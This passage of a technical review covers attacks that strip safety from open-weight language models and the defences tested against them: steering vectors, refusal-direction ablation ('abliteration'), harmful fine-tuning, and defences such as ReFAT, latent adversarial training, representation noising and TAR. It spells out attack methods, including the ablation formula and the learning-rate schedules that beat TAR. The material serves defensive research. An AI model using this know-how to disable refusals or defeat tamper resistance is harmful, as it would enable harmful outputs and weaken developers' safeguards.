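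Fonseca Rivera and Africa warn that attackers could avoid detection by using PCA or similar methods to make steering vectors. They did not report whether those vectors still steer the model towards the intended concept, and a vector that goes unnoticed because it has little effect would be no threat. Another kind of edit overwrites the model's stored record of its own request. Ganesh, Iyer and Ananthan (2025) showed in *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?* that this can redirect an answer, and it may leave the model with nothing to check against.

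### Detection does not bring resistance

To test resistance, Fonseca Rivera and Africa took 150 factual questions from the PopQA dataset and paired each with a plausible wrong answer. They steered five of the models towards the wrong answers at six strengths from 4 to 32. They computed new vectors for each trained model. The table gives the attack success rate, which here is the share of trials that produced the intended wrong answer.

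| Model | Rise in points | Before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.3 | 24.2% → 28.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.6 | 33.0% → 42.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 12.6 | 33.0% → 45.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 13.6 | 21.2% → 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25.4 | 14.1% → 39.6% |

The comparison is confounded because strong steering often made the untrained models incoherent, and an incoherent answer can't count as the intended wrong one. At a strength of 32, 55% of the untrained Qwen 32B model's answers were incoherent. The trained models stayed fluent, so part of the increase may reflect better fluency under steering rather than a stronger tendency towards the wrong answer. Either would help an attacker who wants a particular false answer. The share of correct answers would help to separate the two explanations, but the published results give only the share of intended wrong answers, averaged over all strengths.

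The results on harmful requests are harder to dismiss. Fonseca Rivera and Africa gave Qwen 2.5 32B 100 requests from AdvBench, a collection of plainly harmful instructions. Without steering, the model's compliance rose from 1% before detection training to 23% after it. When they added a vector pointing towards compliance, the rate rose from 2% before training to 34% after it at a steering strength of 4, and from 19% to 55% at a strength of 32.

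The trained model's loss of refusals without steering explains only part of this gap, because steering at a strength of 4 added 11 points to its compliance and 1 point to the untrained model's. Incoherence is a less likely explanation at such a low strength. The steering vector came from the untrained model, so an attacker who recomputed it on the trained model might raise compliance further.

### The cost to other abilities

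Detection training also damaged general ability, most severely in Gemma 2 9B. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. The Qwen models' scores fell less.

Reducing the adapter's strength recovers some of the lost GSM8K performance. At 90% of full strength, Gemma still detected every vector in the test, and its GSM8K score rose to 33.2%. Fonseca Rivera and Africa call this a favourable setting, but the score is still about 50 points below the original model's. At 70%, the score rose to 66.5%, but detection fell to 77%.

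Such a large drop in performance seems avoidable. Hahami and colleagues' best training method lowered MMLU by about two points in both models for which they report it, although their task was narrower and the larger model averaged only 28.3% accuracy on it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that training a single bias vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the activations, improved detection on new concepts by 75 points with no increase in false alarms. Adding this vector changes far less of the model than adding an adapter to every layer.

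### Why steering became easier

Fonseca Rivera and Africa offer two explanations. One is that reporting steering and answering questions use different pathways. They traced the effect of 18 held-out concept vectors through the later layers of Gemma 2 9B. The effects started in different directions and turned towards a shared one. Their average cosine similarity to that direction rose from about 0.2 at the layer of injection to 0.75 at the last layer. When they added the predicted end result directly at the last layer, the model was as likely to report steering as when they steered it normally. Adding the raw vector there did not have this effect.

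The vector therefore leads to a verbal report, but nothing in this process cancels its influence on the rest of the answer. Similarly, when McKenzie and colleagues trained a model to correct itself, it made more attempts but didn't succeed at a higher rate. Separate pathways can explain why detecting the steering doesn't help the trained models resist it, but not why they became easier to steer after training.

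The other explanation is that fine-tuning itself damaged the parts of the model that support factual recall and refusal. This is consistent with the 23% compliance without steering, and with Gemma losing the most general ability and having the largest rise in attack success. Detection rate is a poorer predictor of that rise. DeepSeek 7B detected half of the vectors and its attack success rate rose by 12.6 points, while Qwen 2.5 7B detected 85.5% and its rate rose by 4.3 points. A useful control would be an adapter trained only on the ordinary Alpaca examples. If it caused the same losses, detection training would not be the cause.

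The training targets may also have played a part. In half of the detection cases, the model had to name the concept in the vector, which rewarded it for turning an injected direction into words. Steering towards a wrong answer relies on much the same link between the injected direction and the model's output. JacoDuToit trained a model to keep its original answer while steering was active, which rewards the model for weakening that link. Fonseca Rivera and Africa also suggest an explicit resistance objective, but they leave open whether one model can learn both to detect and to resist steering, or whether training one skill would weaken the other.

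## Training against removal of the refusal direction

The edits in the last two sections mostly added a vector to a model's activations. An attacker who wants answers to harmful requests can instead delete the refusal direction. Two training methods from 2024 have been tested against this attack. Latent adversarial training searches for damaging changes to the activations and trains the model to refuse despite them. Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) uses the deletion as the negative example. On Llama 3 8B, ReFAT cut the attack's success rate from 53% to 10%, while latent adversarial training cut it only to 45%.

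It is less clear how well either method works when the attacker recomputes the refusal direction on the trained model. In a 2025 test on Llama 2 7B, latent adversarial training seemed to help a little against removal of a direction taken from another model, but not against removal of the model's own.

### Deleting a direction

The usual estimate of the refusal direction is a difference of averages, like most steering vectors: harmful requests minus harmless ones, at the last token of the prompt. Dividing it by its length gives r, a vector of length 1. Directional ablation then replaces each activation x with

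x′ = x − r(r·x)

The product r·x measures how far x points along r, and the formula subtracts that much of r from x. For example, if r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), then r·x = 2 and x′ = (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to r. Unlike steering, ablation has no strength to tune. Attackers usually apply it at every layer and token position so that later layers can't add the direction back.

The technique comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). A candidate direction should make the model refuse harmless requests when added and answer harmful ones when removed. The paper also removed refusal from Llama 3 8B by fine-tuning, which took about ten minutes on one GPU, but collecting good harmful answers to train on took real effort. Ablation needs only a list of harmful requests and a list of harmless ones. Writing the deletion permanently into the weights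 is called abliteration.

### Searching for damaging activations

Latent adversarial training applies the worst-edit objective from the first section to changes in the activations. The original, untargeted version searches for the change that makes the refusal y₀ least likely, and that change may produce only nonsense.

Sheshadri and colleagues used a targeted version, whose search aims at a specific harmful reply ỹ. Each training step first chooses the change δ, then updates the weights θ:

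δ* = the δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that minimises ℓ(θ, δ; x, ỹ)

then minimise over θ: ℓ(θ, δ*; x, y₀)

Here ‖δ‖ is the length of the change and ε is the limit on it. The search follows the gradient of the loss in small steps and scales δ back whenever its length exceeds ε. On Llama 2 7B, Sheshadri and colleagues applied the change at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, and only at the positions of the request. The positions of the answer contain a harmful reply in one part of the training step and a refusal in the other.

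The results on Llama 3 8B were strong. GCG, an automated search for a string of text that defeats refusal when added to a request, succeeded 19.7% of the time against the original model and 0.9% against the trained one. For PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, the rate fell from 8.9% to 3.3%, whereas plain refusal training raised it to 14.3%. The model's MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The training also perturbed the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that enter the first layer, so the changes deeper in the network do not account for all of the improvement. These attacks all worked through text, and none edited the model's activations directly.

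### Using the deletion as the negative example

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, replaced the search with a single known edit. Their objective has three terms:

minimise over θ: p·E[ℓ(θ, ablation; x, y₀)] + (1 − p)·E[ℓ(θ; x, y₀)] + E[ℓ(θ; u, a)]

The first term trains the model to refuse a harmful request x while the refusal direction is removed, and the second trains it to refuse the same kind of request with no edit. The third uses clean examples, each pairing a harmless request u with a helpful answer a. With p set to 0.5, half of the refusal training took place with the direction removed.

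Because the model changes during training, Yu and colleagues recomputed the refusal direction for each layer every four steps, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. On Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, they removed these directions from layer 8 upwards, about the last three-quarters of the network. This needs no gradient search. By their count, the method uses 1.5 times as many forward passes as ordinary fine-tuning and the same number of backward passes, while latent adversarial training uses 11 times as many of both.

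They tested the trained models on 400 harmful requests under ablation. The table gives the attack success rate.

| Added training | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 85.6% | 92.8% |
| Plain refusal training | 50.8% | 70.0% | 44.2% |
| Adversarial training on text attacks | 43.9% | 44.6% | not tested |
| Adversarial training on input embeddings | 36.5% | 67.2% | 64.4% |
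| Latent adversarial training | 45.0% | not tested | not tested |
| ReFAT | 10.4% | 21.1% | 18.8% |

The figure for latent adversarial training comes from the model that Sheshadri and colleagues released. ReFAT trained on nearly the same edit that the test used, so its lead is unsurprising. On Llama 3 8B, ReFAT lowered the success rate under ablation to the original model's rate without an attack. Ablation still clearly raised the success rate on the other two models, where ReFAT's rates without an attack were only 5% to 6%.

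The improvement on text attacks is more informative, because ReFAT did not train on any. On Llama 3 8B, it cut GCG's success rate from 27.1% to 13.3% and PAIR's from 29.9% to 11.5%. Latent adversarial training did better against GCG (9.1%) and worse against PAIR (20.7%). Yu and colleagues explain ReFAT's improvement on these attacks by showing that successful jailbreaks shift activations away from the refusal direction. When they restored activations along that direction to their usual level for harmful requests, all four text attacks they studied became far less effective. The remaining GCG successes often made the model respond in Italian or slang, which looked very different from the requests used to compute the direction.

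Yu and colleagues also argue that ablation is close to the worst possible change. As evidence, they compared the refusal direction with 99 random directions of the same length, and the refusal direction from late layers ranked among the most damaging. This is weak evidence, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction that matters.

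The larger gap is that Yu and colleagues do not say whether they recomputed the direction on each finished model before attacking it, although they did recompute it throughout training. JacoDuToit's steering results leave the same question open.

Later methods differ in whether they recompute the refusal direction during training. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes training the model while ablating one direction computed in advance. Directions recomputed during training were unstable and often failed the two checks. Abliteration-resistant tuning, from *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), recomputes the direction and picks the most damaging layer as it trains, but it only lowered attack success to 49%, from 93% on the undefended base model.

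### Borrowed directions and the model's own

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) tested whether the source of the refusal vector matters. They compared three versions of Llama 2 7B: the ordinary chat model, one with adversarial training on its input embeddings, and one with untargeted latent adversarial training at the fourth layer. They computed each vector from layer 14 activations on 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. They then ablated that direction at every layer and gave the models 520 harmful requests.

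The table shows how often each model still refused, so a higher figure is better for the defender.

| Model under attack | Its own vector | Vector from the ordinary model | Vector from the latent-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat model | 20.4% | (its own) | 10.8% |
| Embedding-space training | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 16.9% | 25.8% | (its own) |

With the ordinary model's vector, the latent-trained model has a refusal rate of 25.8%, compared with 20.4% for the ordinary model. Abbas and colleagues call this gain marginal and "not definitive". With each model's own vector, the latent-trained model has the lowest refusal rate. It is clearly worse than the embedding-trained model on this test, but it may not be worse than the ordinary model, because its 95% confidence interval (13.7% to 20.1%) overlaps the ordinary model's (16.9% to 23.9%).

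The last column complicates that ranking. The embedding-trained model refused 38.1% of requests under its own vector but only 13.7% under the latent-trained model's. Its good result therefore came largely from using a vector that poorly captured what the model relied on. Under the most damaging vector tried against each model, the refusal rates are 10.8% for the ordinary model, 13.7% for embedding-space training and 16.9% for latent adversarial training, which puts the latent-trained model slightly ahead. Recomputing the vector on the defended model is an important test, but it doesn't always give the strongest attack, so an adaptive attacker would try vectors from several sources.

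Abbas and colleagues think the latent-trained model gives a better vector because its refusal signal is more concentrated, although they had expected the training to disperse it. They split the differences between harmful and harmless activations into components, ordered by how much of the variation each explains. The first two components explained 54% and 20% of the variation in the latent-trained model, 49% and 5% in the ordinary model, and 44% and 5% in the embedding-trained model. The explanation is plausible, but it is incomplete because most of the extra concentration is in the second component and the attack removes only one direction.

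The results cover one small model and a simpler kind of latent adversarial training than the targeted version Sheshadri and colleagues used, so they may not apply to that version.

### A worked example

A model can learn to withstand the edit used in its training without becoming any harder to attack, as a small calculation shows. Suppose an activation h has two numbers, and the model refuses when the score w·h + b is above zero. A harmful request gives h = (2, 1) and a harmless one gives h = (−2, −3). At first, w = (3, 4) and b = 0.

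The developer trains against one edit, −2(1, 0), which lowers the first number by 2. The model can learn w = (0, 5) and b = 5, which gives the first number zero weight.

| | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, no edit | 10 | 10 |
| Harmless request, no edit | −18 | −10 |
| Harmful request, trained edit | 4 | 10 |
| Harmful request, old worst edit | 0 | 2 |
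| Harmful request, new worst edit | not applicable | 0 |

The model still classifies both requests correctly, and the trained edit no longer has any effect. But the worst edit of length 2 points directly opposite to w and lowers the score by 2‖w‖. Since ‖w‖ is 5 both before and after training, the drop is still 10, which brings the score to zero, where refusal fails. The worst edit has changed only in direction, from (−1.2, −1.6) to (0, −2). A tester who reused the old worst edit would get a score of 2 and conclude that training had helped.

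Shrinking w reduces the damage from any given edit, but it isn't a workable defense. If w and b both halve, the harmful request's score halves too, so the edit needed to bring it to zero is as long as before. If w shrinks while b stays at 5, the harmless request soon scores above zero and the model refuses it, which the clean examples rule out. Keeping the two requests 20 points apart, as they are after training, requires w·(4, 4) = 20, so ‖w‖ can't fall below 20/‖(4, 4)‖, or about 3.5.

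The weights that reach this minimum are w = (2.5, 2.5) with b = 2.5. They give the same scores of 10 and −10 without an edit, and the worst edit of length 2 lowers the harmful request's score to about 2.9. Training with a search for the worst edit would favour this solution, but training on the single sampled edit would not, because under that edit the harmful request scores only 5 with these weights, compared with 10 with w = (0, 5).

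The example leaves out a lot. It holds the activations fixed, but real training can also move the activations for harmful and harmless requests further apart. It has only one layer, but in a real network later layers sometimes compensate for a deleted component. It also assumes the attacker knows w exactly. A real attacker has to estimate a direction from averages and may do it badly, as happened with the embedding-trained model.

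With a linear score, the model also can't use one signal as a backup for the other. Suppose the model instead refused whenever either number was above zero. An attacker would then have to push both numbers down to zero, which takes an edit of length √5, or about 2.2. An edit of length 2 would be enough if the model relied only on the first number, and an edit of length 1 if it relied only on the second.

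### Spreading refusal over more directions

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tried to build this kind of backup into a model. Earlier research had found several directions connected with refusal, but Coalson and Hong showed in four models that removing one of them still disabled refusal, so the others were not working as backups.

In each round of training, they find a direction that disables refusal in the current model, add it to those found earlier, and train the model to refuse with all of them removed. The model then has to base its refusals on something new. In the notation above, they replace x with x − Q(Qᵀx), where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions found so far. A penalty keeps answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

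The attack success rate averaged 1.6% across six jailbreaks. The training recomputes its refusal directions on the current model, but these headline results cover only attacks through prompts. They don't measure resistance to an attacker who computes a new refusal direction on the finished model and deletes it.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, asked why refusal ends up in so few directions to begin with, and traced part of the answer to repetitive wording. When a model trains on a refusal that begins with the token t, the gradient of the loss on that first token, at the last layer, is

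g = −u_t + Σ p_k u_k

where u_k is the vector the model uses to score token k as the next token, and p_k is the probability it currently gives that token. If every refusal begins with "I'm sorry", every training case contributes the same −u_t, and the changes pile up along one direction.

Labunets measured the spread with the stable rank, which is 1 when all the changes lie along a single line and k when they spread evenly over k directions. For the first tokens themselves, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of the most common opening. Sixteen equally common openings therefore give a stable rank of 16, although the spread inside the model is much smaller.

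To test the idea, Labunets fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between one and 16 different refusal openings. More openings raised the stable rank and made ablation less effective. At any stage of training, ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with eight openings and at most 37.5 with 16, a difference of seven questions out of 40.

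Labunets recomputed the vector on each fine-tuned model, using the same questions as in the attack, which favours the attacker. The test's main weakness is that the attack removed only one direction. Spreading refusal over several directions should make a single deletion less effective, but an attacker can delete several. Labunets did not test such attacks and does not expect varied openings to be a complete defence. The method takes little extra work, though, since it changes only the target answers and needs no edits during training.

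A related approach trains models on longer refusals that spread the refusal signal over many tokens. According to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), refusals fell by at most 10% when these models were abliterated, compared with 70% to 80% in ordinary models.

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, argue that all such training leaves the underlying weakness in place. As long as harmful and harmless requests produce clearly different activations, an attacker can estimate a new direction from other requests, another layer or another token position. They train the model to make the two groups overlap along the direction an attacker would find. Their measure of separation at each layer is

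d = (difference between the two averages along r)² / (sum of the two variances along r)

Dividing by the variances stops the model from lowering d by shrinking its activations. Training recomputes r for every batch and concentrates on the requests that are easiest to tell apart. Other terms in the loss preserve the original model's refusals and its helpful answers, because a model that could no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones would have no basis for refusing them.

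Brugere and colleagues compared their method with six others, including ReFAT and latent adversarial training, on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They estimated directions on the defended models, ran each attack at the layer where it did the most damage, and repeated both the training and the attacks with three random seeds. This is a much harder test than using a direction estimated on another model. Their method had the best average score on a measure that combines resistance and answer quality. They tested prefilling and attacks that delete directions, including one that deletes several, but they did not test retraining.

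### How the post-training method affects steering

How a developer first teaches refusal also affects its structure inside the model. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B in three ways: ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers, fine-tuning that added written reasoning about whether the request was harmful, and ORPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In all three models, the refusal directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one from training with reasoning.

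Nguyen and colleagues computed steering vectors separately for each trained model, but they mostly steered towards refusal, to see whether it would make the models safer. In Gemma trained with reasoning, steering at the layers where the refusal direction was most prominent cut the success rate of jailbreak prompts from 36.0% to 17.2%. In Gemma with ordinary fine-tuning, it cut the rate only from 43.2% to 35.2%. A model that responds strongly to a push towards refusal might respond just as strongly to a push away from it, but they did not test this.

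They steered away from refusal in only two cases, both meant to reduce unnecessary refusals of harmless requests:

| Model and training | Harmless requests refused | Jailbreak prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, ORPO | 31.6% → 20.4% | 3.2% → 4.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 63.6% → 44.0% | 31.2% → 39.6% |

The Gemma model hardly became less safe, while the share of jailbreak prompts that the Qwen model answered rose by about eight percentage points. The comparison can't show that ORPO caused the difference, because the underlying models differ too. Nguyen and colleagues ran each setting once and weren't trying to break the models. They stopped at a steering strength of 20, where both models still scored as well on MMLU as they had without steering, so an attacker would have had room to steer harder.

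## TAR: rehearsing retraining attacks during training

The defences described so far train a model to withstand changes to its activations. An attacker who has the weights can also retrain the model, which quickly undoes ordinary refusal training. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, uses retraining as the negative example. At each step, the developer simulates a short retraining attack, measures how well it worked, and adjusts the pre-attack weights to make the attack less effective.

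In the TAR paper's tests, 500-step attacks left a protected model near chance on questions about hazardous chemistry and cybersecurity, and about ten points above chance on biology. The protection lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by about 11 points. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) then recovered most of the suppressed biology knowledge with longer attacks of the same general kind. In some cases they only had to change the order of the attacker's training data.

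### Why a short run of fine-tuning removes refusals

Refusal training mostly changes when a model uses a harmful ability and leaves the ability in place. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies that located safety behaviour in a small share of the weights and found the harmful abilities intact. An attacker therefore has little to teach the model and only a small change to reverse. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same explanation for why harmful fine-tuning works quickly.

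More refusal training doesn't fix this. Rosati and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B on refusals to 10,000 harmful requests, then attacked both this model and the original by fine-tuning them on harmful answers. They used a classifier to score the harmfulness of each model's answers from 0 to 1. Before the attack, both models scored 0.05. After the weakest attack, which used 1,000 examples, the original scored 0.47 and the model with extra refusal training scored 0.75. With 10,000 examples, both scored about 0.75.

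The training objective helps explain this. Refusal training lowers the loss on refusals at the current weights θ, and that loss does not depend on the weights an attacker would reach from θ. If two models refuse equally often, the objective does not favour one that is a thousand training steps from compliance over one that is ten steps away.

### Self-destructing models and representation noising

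*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) describes a training method that aims to make a model no more useful for a harmful task than one with random weights, so that an attacker would gain nothing by starting from it. An inner loop fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task for a few steps, and an outer loop changes the original weights to make the copy's loss as high as possible. The training objective also includes a term that keeps the model good at a permitted task.

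They tested it on the very small language model BERT-tiny, using professional biographies with the pronouns replaced by "they". The permitted task was identifying the person's profession, and the blocked task was identifying their gender. The attacker got 50 attempts to find good fine-tuning settings, with up to 1,000 steps each. After these attacks, a model trained with 16 inner steps did little better on the blocked task than a model with random weights. A version with no inner steps, which only removed gender information from the current activations, gave no protection after fine-tuning. The simulated attack was therefore essential, but the test was a two-way classification task on a model thousands of times smaller than those in the rest of this section.

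Rosati and colleagues took a different route with representation noising, which doesn't simulate an attack. Its loss is

ℓ(harmless text) + α·(distance of harmful activations from random noise) − β·ℓ(harmful text)

The first part preserves ordinary ability. The second pushes the activations for harmful text towards noise at every layer, so that fine-tuning has less to build on, and the third makes harmful text less likely. In tests, the defended Llama 2 model scored 0.12 for harmfulness after the strongest attack, compared with 0.73 for the original model. Without the noise term, the score was 0.77.

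### TAR's objective

TAR applies the same two loops to Llama 3 8B. Tamirisa and colleagues mainly used it to suppress knowledge, training separate models for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each model needs a forget set of texts on the hazardous subject and a retain set of texts on which it should stay competent.

Training has two stages. The first installs an ordinary safeguard, which maps the activations for each token of a forget-set text to a fixed random vector. The second makes that safeguard harder to remove:

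minimise over θ: λ₁·E[L_TR(A(θ); x_f)] + λ₂·L_R(θ; x_r), with A drawn from a set of simulated attacks

A(θ) stands for the weights after attack A retrains θ. The text x_f comes from a part of the forget set that the simulated attacker did not train on, and x_r comes from the retain set. This is the basic negative-example objective from the first section, with an entire fine-tuning run as the edit.

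The tamper-resistance loss L_TR is low when the attacked model is as uncertain as possible about the next token:

L_TR = Σ p_k ln p_k

Here p_k is the probability the attacked model gives to token k. The sum is the negative of the entropy, so minimising it maximises the entropy. With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the maximum entropy is about 11.76, reached when every token is equally likely.

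Henderson and colleagues had maximised the attacker's loss rather than entropy. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried a capped version of this objective on Llama 3, the model learned to raise the attacker's loss in the first few steps, but the loss then fell again. When they maximised entropy, the model eventually learned to keep the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated attack.

The retain loss L_R protects benign abilities:

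L_R = ℓ(θ; x_r) + ‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

The first term is the ordinary prediction loss. The second penalises changes in the model's activations h from h₀, their values at the end of the first stage.

### One outer step

For the biology model, a single step of the second stage works as follows:

1. Choose an attack. It fine-tunes on one of two forget sets, or on the retain set first and a forget set afterwards, at one of two learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights).
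2. Run the attack for 64 steps from the current weights θ.
3. At intervals along the way, for instance every fourth step, compute L_TR on the same batch of unseen forget-set text, and add up the gradients.
4. Return to θ and compute the gradient of the retain loss there.
5. Move θ against the weighted sum of the two gradients, with weights of 4 for tamper resistance and 1 for retention. Discard the attacked weights.

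Tamirisa and colleagues repeated this 750 times on eight A100 GPUs, for a total of about 48,000 simulated attack steps. Step 3 saves a lot of computing because each point along one 64-step attack stands in for a shorter attack that would otherwise need its own run.

### The gradient approximation

The developer wants to know how to change the starting weights, but L_TR depends on the weights at the end of the attack. Suppose the attacker takes one plain gradient step with learning rate η, from θ₀ to θ₁. By the chain rule, the exact gradient with respect to the starting weights is

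(I − ηH)·g

where g is the gradient of L_TR at θ₁, I is the identity matrix and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the attacker's loss at θ₀. A 64-step attack has 64 such factors, one for each step. Computing their combined effect on a model with eight billion weights would take far too much memory and time.

TAR leaves these factors out and uses g alone, which treats the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights. For example, suppose an attack moves one weight from 2.0 to 2.5, and a lower final value would improve L_TR. TAR then lowers the starting value, as if the next attack would again add 0.5. This takes little computation because it needs only ordinary gradients, but it doesn't account for how a different starting point would change the attacker's weight updates.

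### Results and costs

Every simulated attack on the biology model lasted 64 steps, changed all the weights, used the AdamW optimiser and ran at its full learning rate from the first step. The 26 test attacks lasted 500 steps. They differed in optimiser, learning rate and schedule, batch size and texts, and two used LoRA. Chemistry and cybersecurity had 24 test attacks each.

Most of these attacks differed in some way from those used in training, but 20 of the 26 biology attacks fine-tuned on a forget set that was also used in training, and only two used a set of texts that was absent from TAR's training. Tamirisa and colleagues also added some attacks to the test after finding that they broke earlier versions of TAR.

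The table shows accuracy on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Guessing scores 25%. LLMU is an unlearning method that doesn't simulate attacks. The last column gives accuracy on MMLU, excluding the subjects related to each hazard.

| Subject | No defence | TAR, before → after attack | LLMU, before → after attack | MMLU, no defence → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
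| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% → 35.2% | 29.9% → 61.3% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% → 27.1% | 30.1% → 44.3% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% → 28.6% | 27.6% → 41.3% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

The biology result is the most informative because the undefended model had far more knowledge of biology than of chemistry or cybersecurity, so an attack had more to recover. An adapted version of Henderson and colleagues' method reached 50.6% on biology after the attacks, and its MMLU score was only 49.1%.

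The model's resistance came from simulating attacks in the second stage. The first stage alone brought biology accuracy down to 27.3%, but the test attacks raised it to 61.6%. The first stage also accounted for 7.6 of the 12.6 points that the biology model lost on MMLU. In the second stage, the developer can trade general ability for resistance by adjusting the tamper-resistance weight. With a weight of 1 instead of 4, biology accuracy after the attacks was 39.9% and MMLU was 62.5%. The higher weight lowered accuracy after the attacks by another 4.7 points, but it also lowered MMLU by 7.8 points.

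When TAR withstood an attack, the attacked model usually lost its general abilities too. This is a success for the defender, but an ordinary user could break the model in the same way if their data happened to include the forbidden subject. Fine-tuning on economics texts worked normally, raising the biology-protected model's economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% and its hazardous biology score only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

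TAR did much less for refusals. For this version, Tamirisa and colleagues replaced the entropy loss with one that rewards the attacked model for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer, and ran 100 outer steps. The result was a modest advantage after an attack. When both models were fine-tuned on 541 harmful conversations, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against ordinary Llama 3 8B. But TAR made the model worse at refusing in normal use. Before that fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 31.4% of the time against the TAR model and 14.7% against the ordinary one. TAR also lowered the MT-Bench conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3.

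### What changed in the retests

The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. Qi and colleagues tested the released biology models using only fine-tuning attacks, the kind TAR was meant to resist, and most of these ran for 1,000 steps. The undefended model scores about 70% on this test.

| Change to the test | Earlier result | Result in the retest |
|---|---|---|
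| Five random data orders for each of three original attacks | About 25%, 45% and 25% | Above 60% in the best run of each |
| Learning rate raised more slowly at first and lowered later | Not tested | Most of the knowledge recovered, consistently |
| Fine-tuning only on retain-set biology texts, with the same schedule | Not tested | Most of the knowledge recovered |
| Questions put in the model's usual chat format, with no retraining (first release) | About 25% | Above 45% |

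The first change is to run the same attack a few more times and keep the best result, which any attacker can do without knowing anything about the defence. Qi and colleagues also replaced the attack code with a widely used fine-tuning library, and the attacks became stronger and more consistent.

The new learning-rate schedule, by contrast, was an adaptive attack. Qi and colleagues noticed that the attacker's loss shot up in the first few steps because the gradients were extremely large. They suspected that these gradients caused updates large enough to wreck the model, and that smaller first steps would prevent this. With the new schedule, the spike largely disappeared and the loss fell smoothly. The attack used no more compute than the original ones.

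Tamirisa and colleagues chose the entropy loss because the alternative stopped an attacker only in the first few steps. The retest suggests the released model's resistance still depended heavily on what happened in those steps.

TAR was supposed to have removed the hazardous knowledge. If fine-tuning on retain-set texts brings it back, the knowledge was probably still in the weights. But these texts were also about biology, so they may have overlapped a little with the forgotten subject. The same test on representation noising is cleaner. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned that model on 100 harmless examples, with no harmful questions, and it largely went back to answering harmful requests.

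Representation noising also failed when the original attacks were repeated with different data orders. At the two higher learning rates, the worst of five runs produced a model about as harmful as the undefended one. In the original evaluation, 75.3% of the test questions also appeared in the data used for training and attacking the model. The attack code also spent part of the attacker's training on predicting the blank tokens that pad short texts. Separating the datasets and correcting the code left almost no difference between the defended and undefended models.

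A known failure also had little effect on TAR's average result. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that LoRA attacks largely broke TAR, but only two of the 28 attacks in the original biology test used LoRA.

The side effects were also larger than the MMLU scores had suggested. In Qi and colleagues' tests, TAR lowered Llama 3 8B's score on school maths problems (GSM8K) from 74.4% to 4.8% and its score on programming problems (HumanEval) from 54.7% to 21.1%. The model often produced nonsense, even when asked what microbiology is. It also complied with 18.8% of the harmful requests in one test set, up from 4.3%, although this model's TAR training was about biology, not refusals.

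### The reply from TAR's developers

In a revised version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues accepted two of the criticisms. Their retain set had contained a lot of material from the forget set, which explained why the chat format brought back hazardous knowledge. They cleaned the data and trained new models, and the problem disappeared. Qi and colleagues confirmed the fix on the new biology model, which they also used for the other TAR results in the table above.

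The second problem was that the data-shuffling code ignored the random seeds the researchers set, so the data orders in their tests had also occurred in training. After fixing this, they found that resistance at 1,000 steps varied with the data order, as Qi and colleagues had reported. They maintain that resistance is consistent up to 500 steps for nearly all their attacks, and the revised paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps, not thousands. The results given earlier come from this version.

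The narrower claim is easier to defend, but an attacker could get around it cheaply by training for more steps. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that 10,000 fine-tuning steps on a small model in another study cost about $200. At that rate, going from 500 steps to 1,000 would cost about $10 more. The revised tests still average over attacks and random seeds, and they don't include the learning-rate schedule that worked most reliably for Qi and colleagues.

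### What a short simulated attack can teach

Simulating an attack during training can protect a model against longer attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues trained versions of TAR with 8, 16, 32 and 64 simulated steps, then attacked each for 1,000 steps. The longer the simulation, the longer the attacker's loss stayed high. This makes sense if the real attack begins like the simulated one. Each step starts where the previous one ended, so an attack that has broken the model by step 64 starts step 65 from a poor position.

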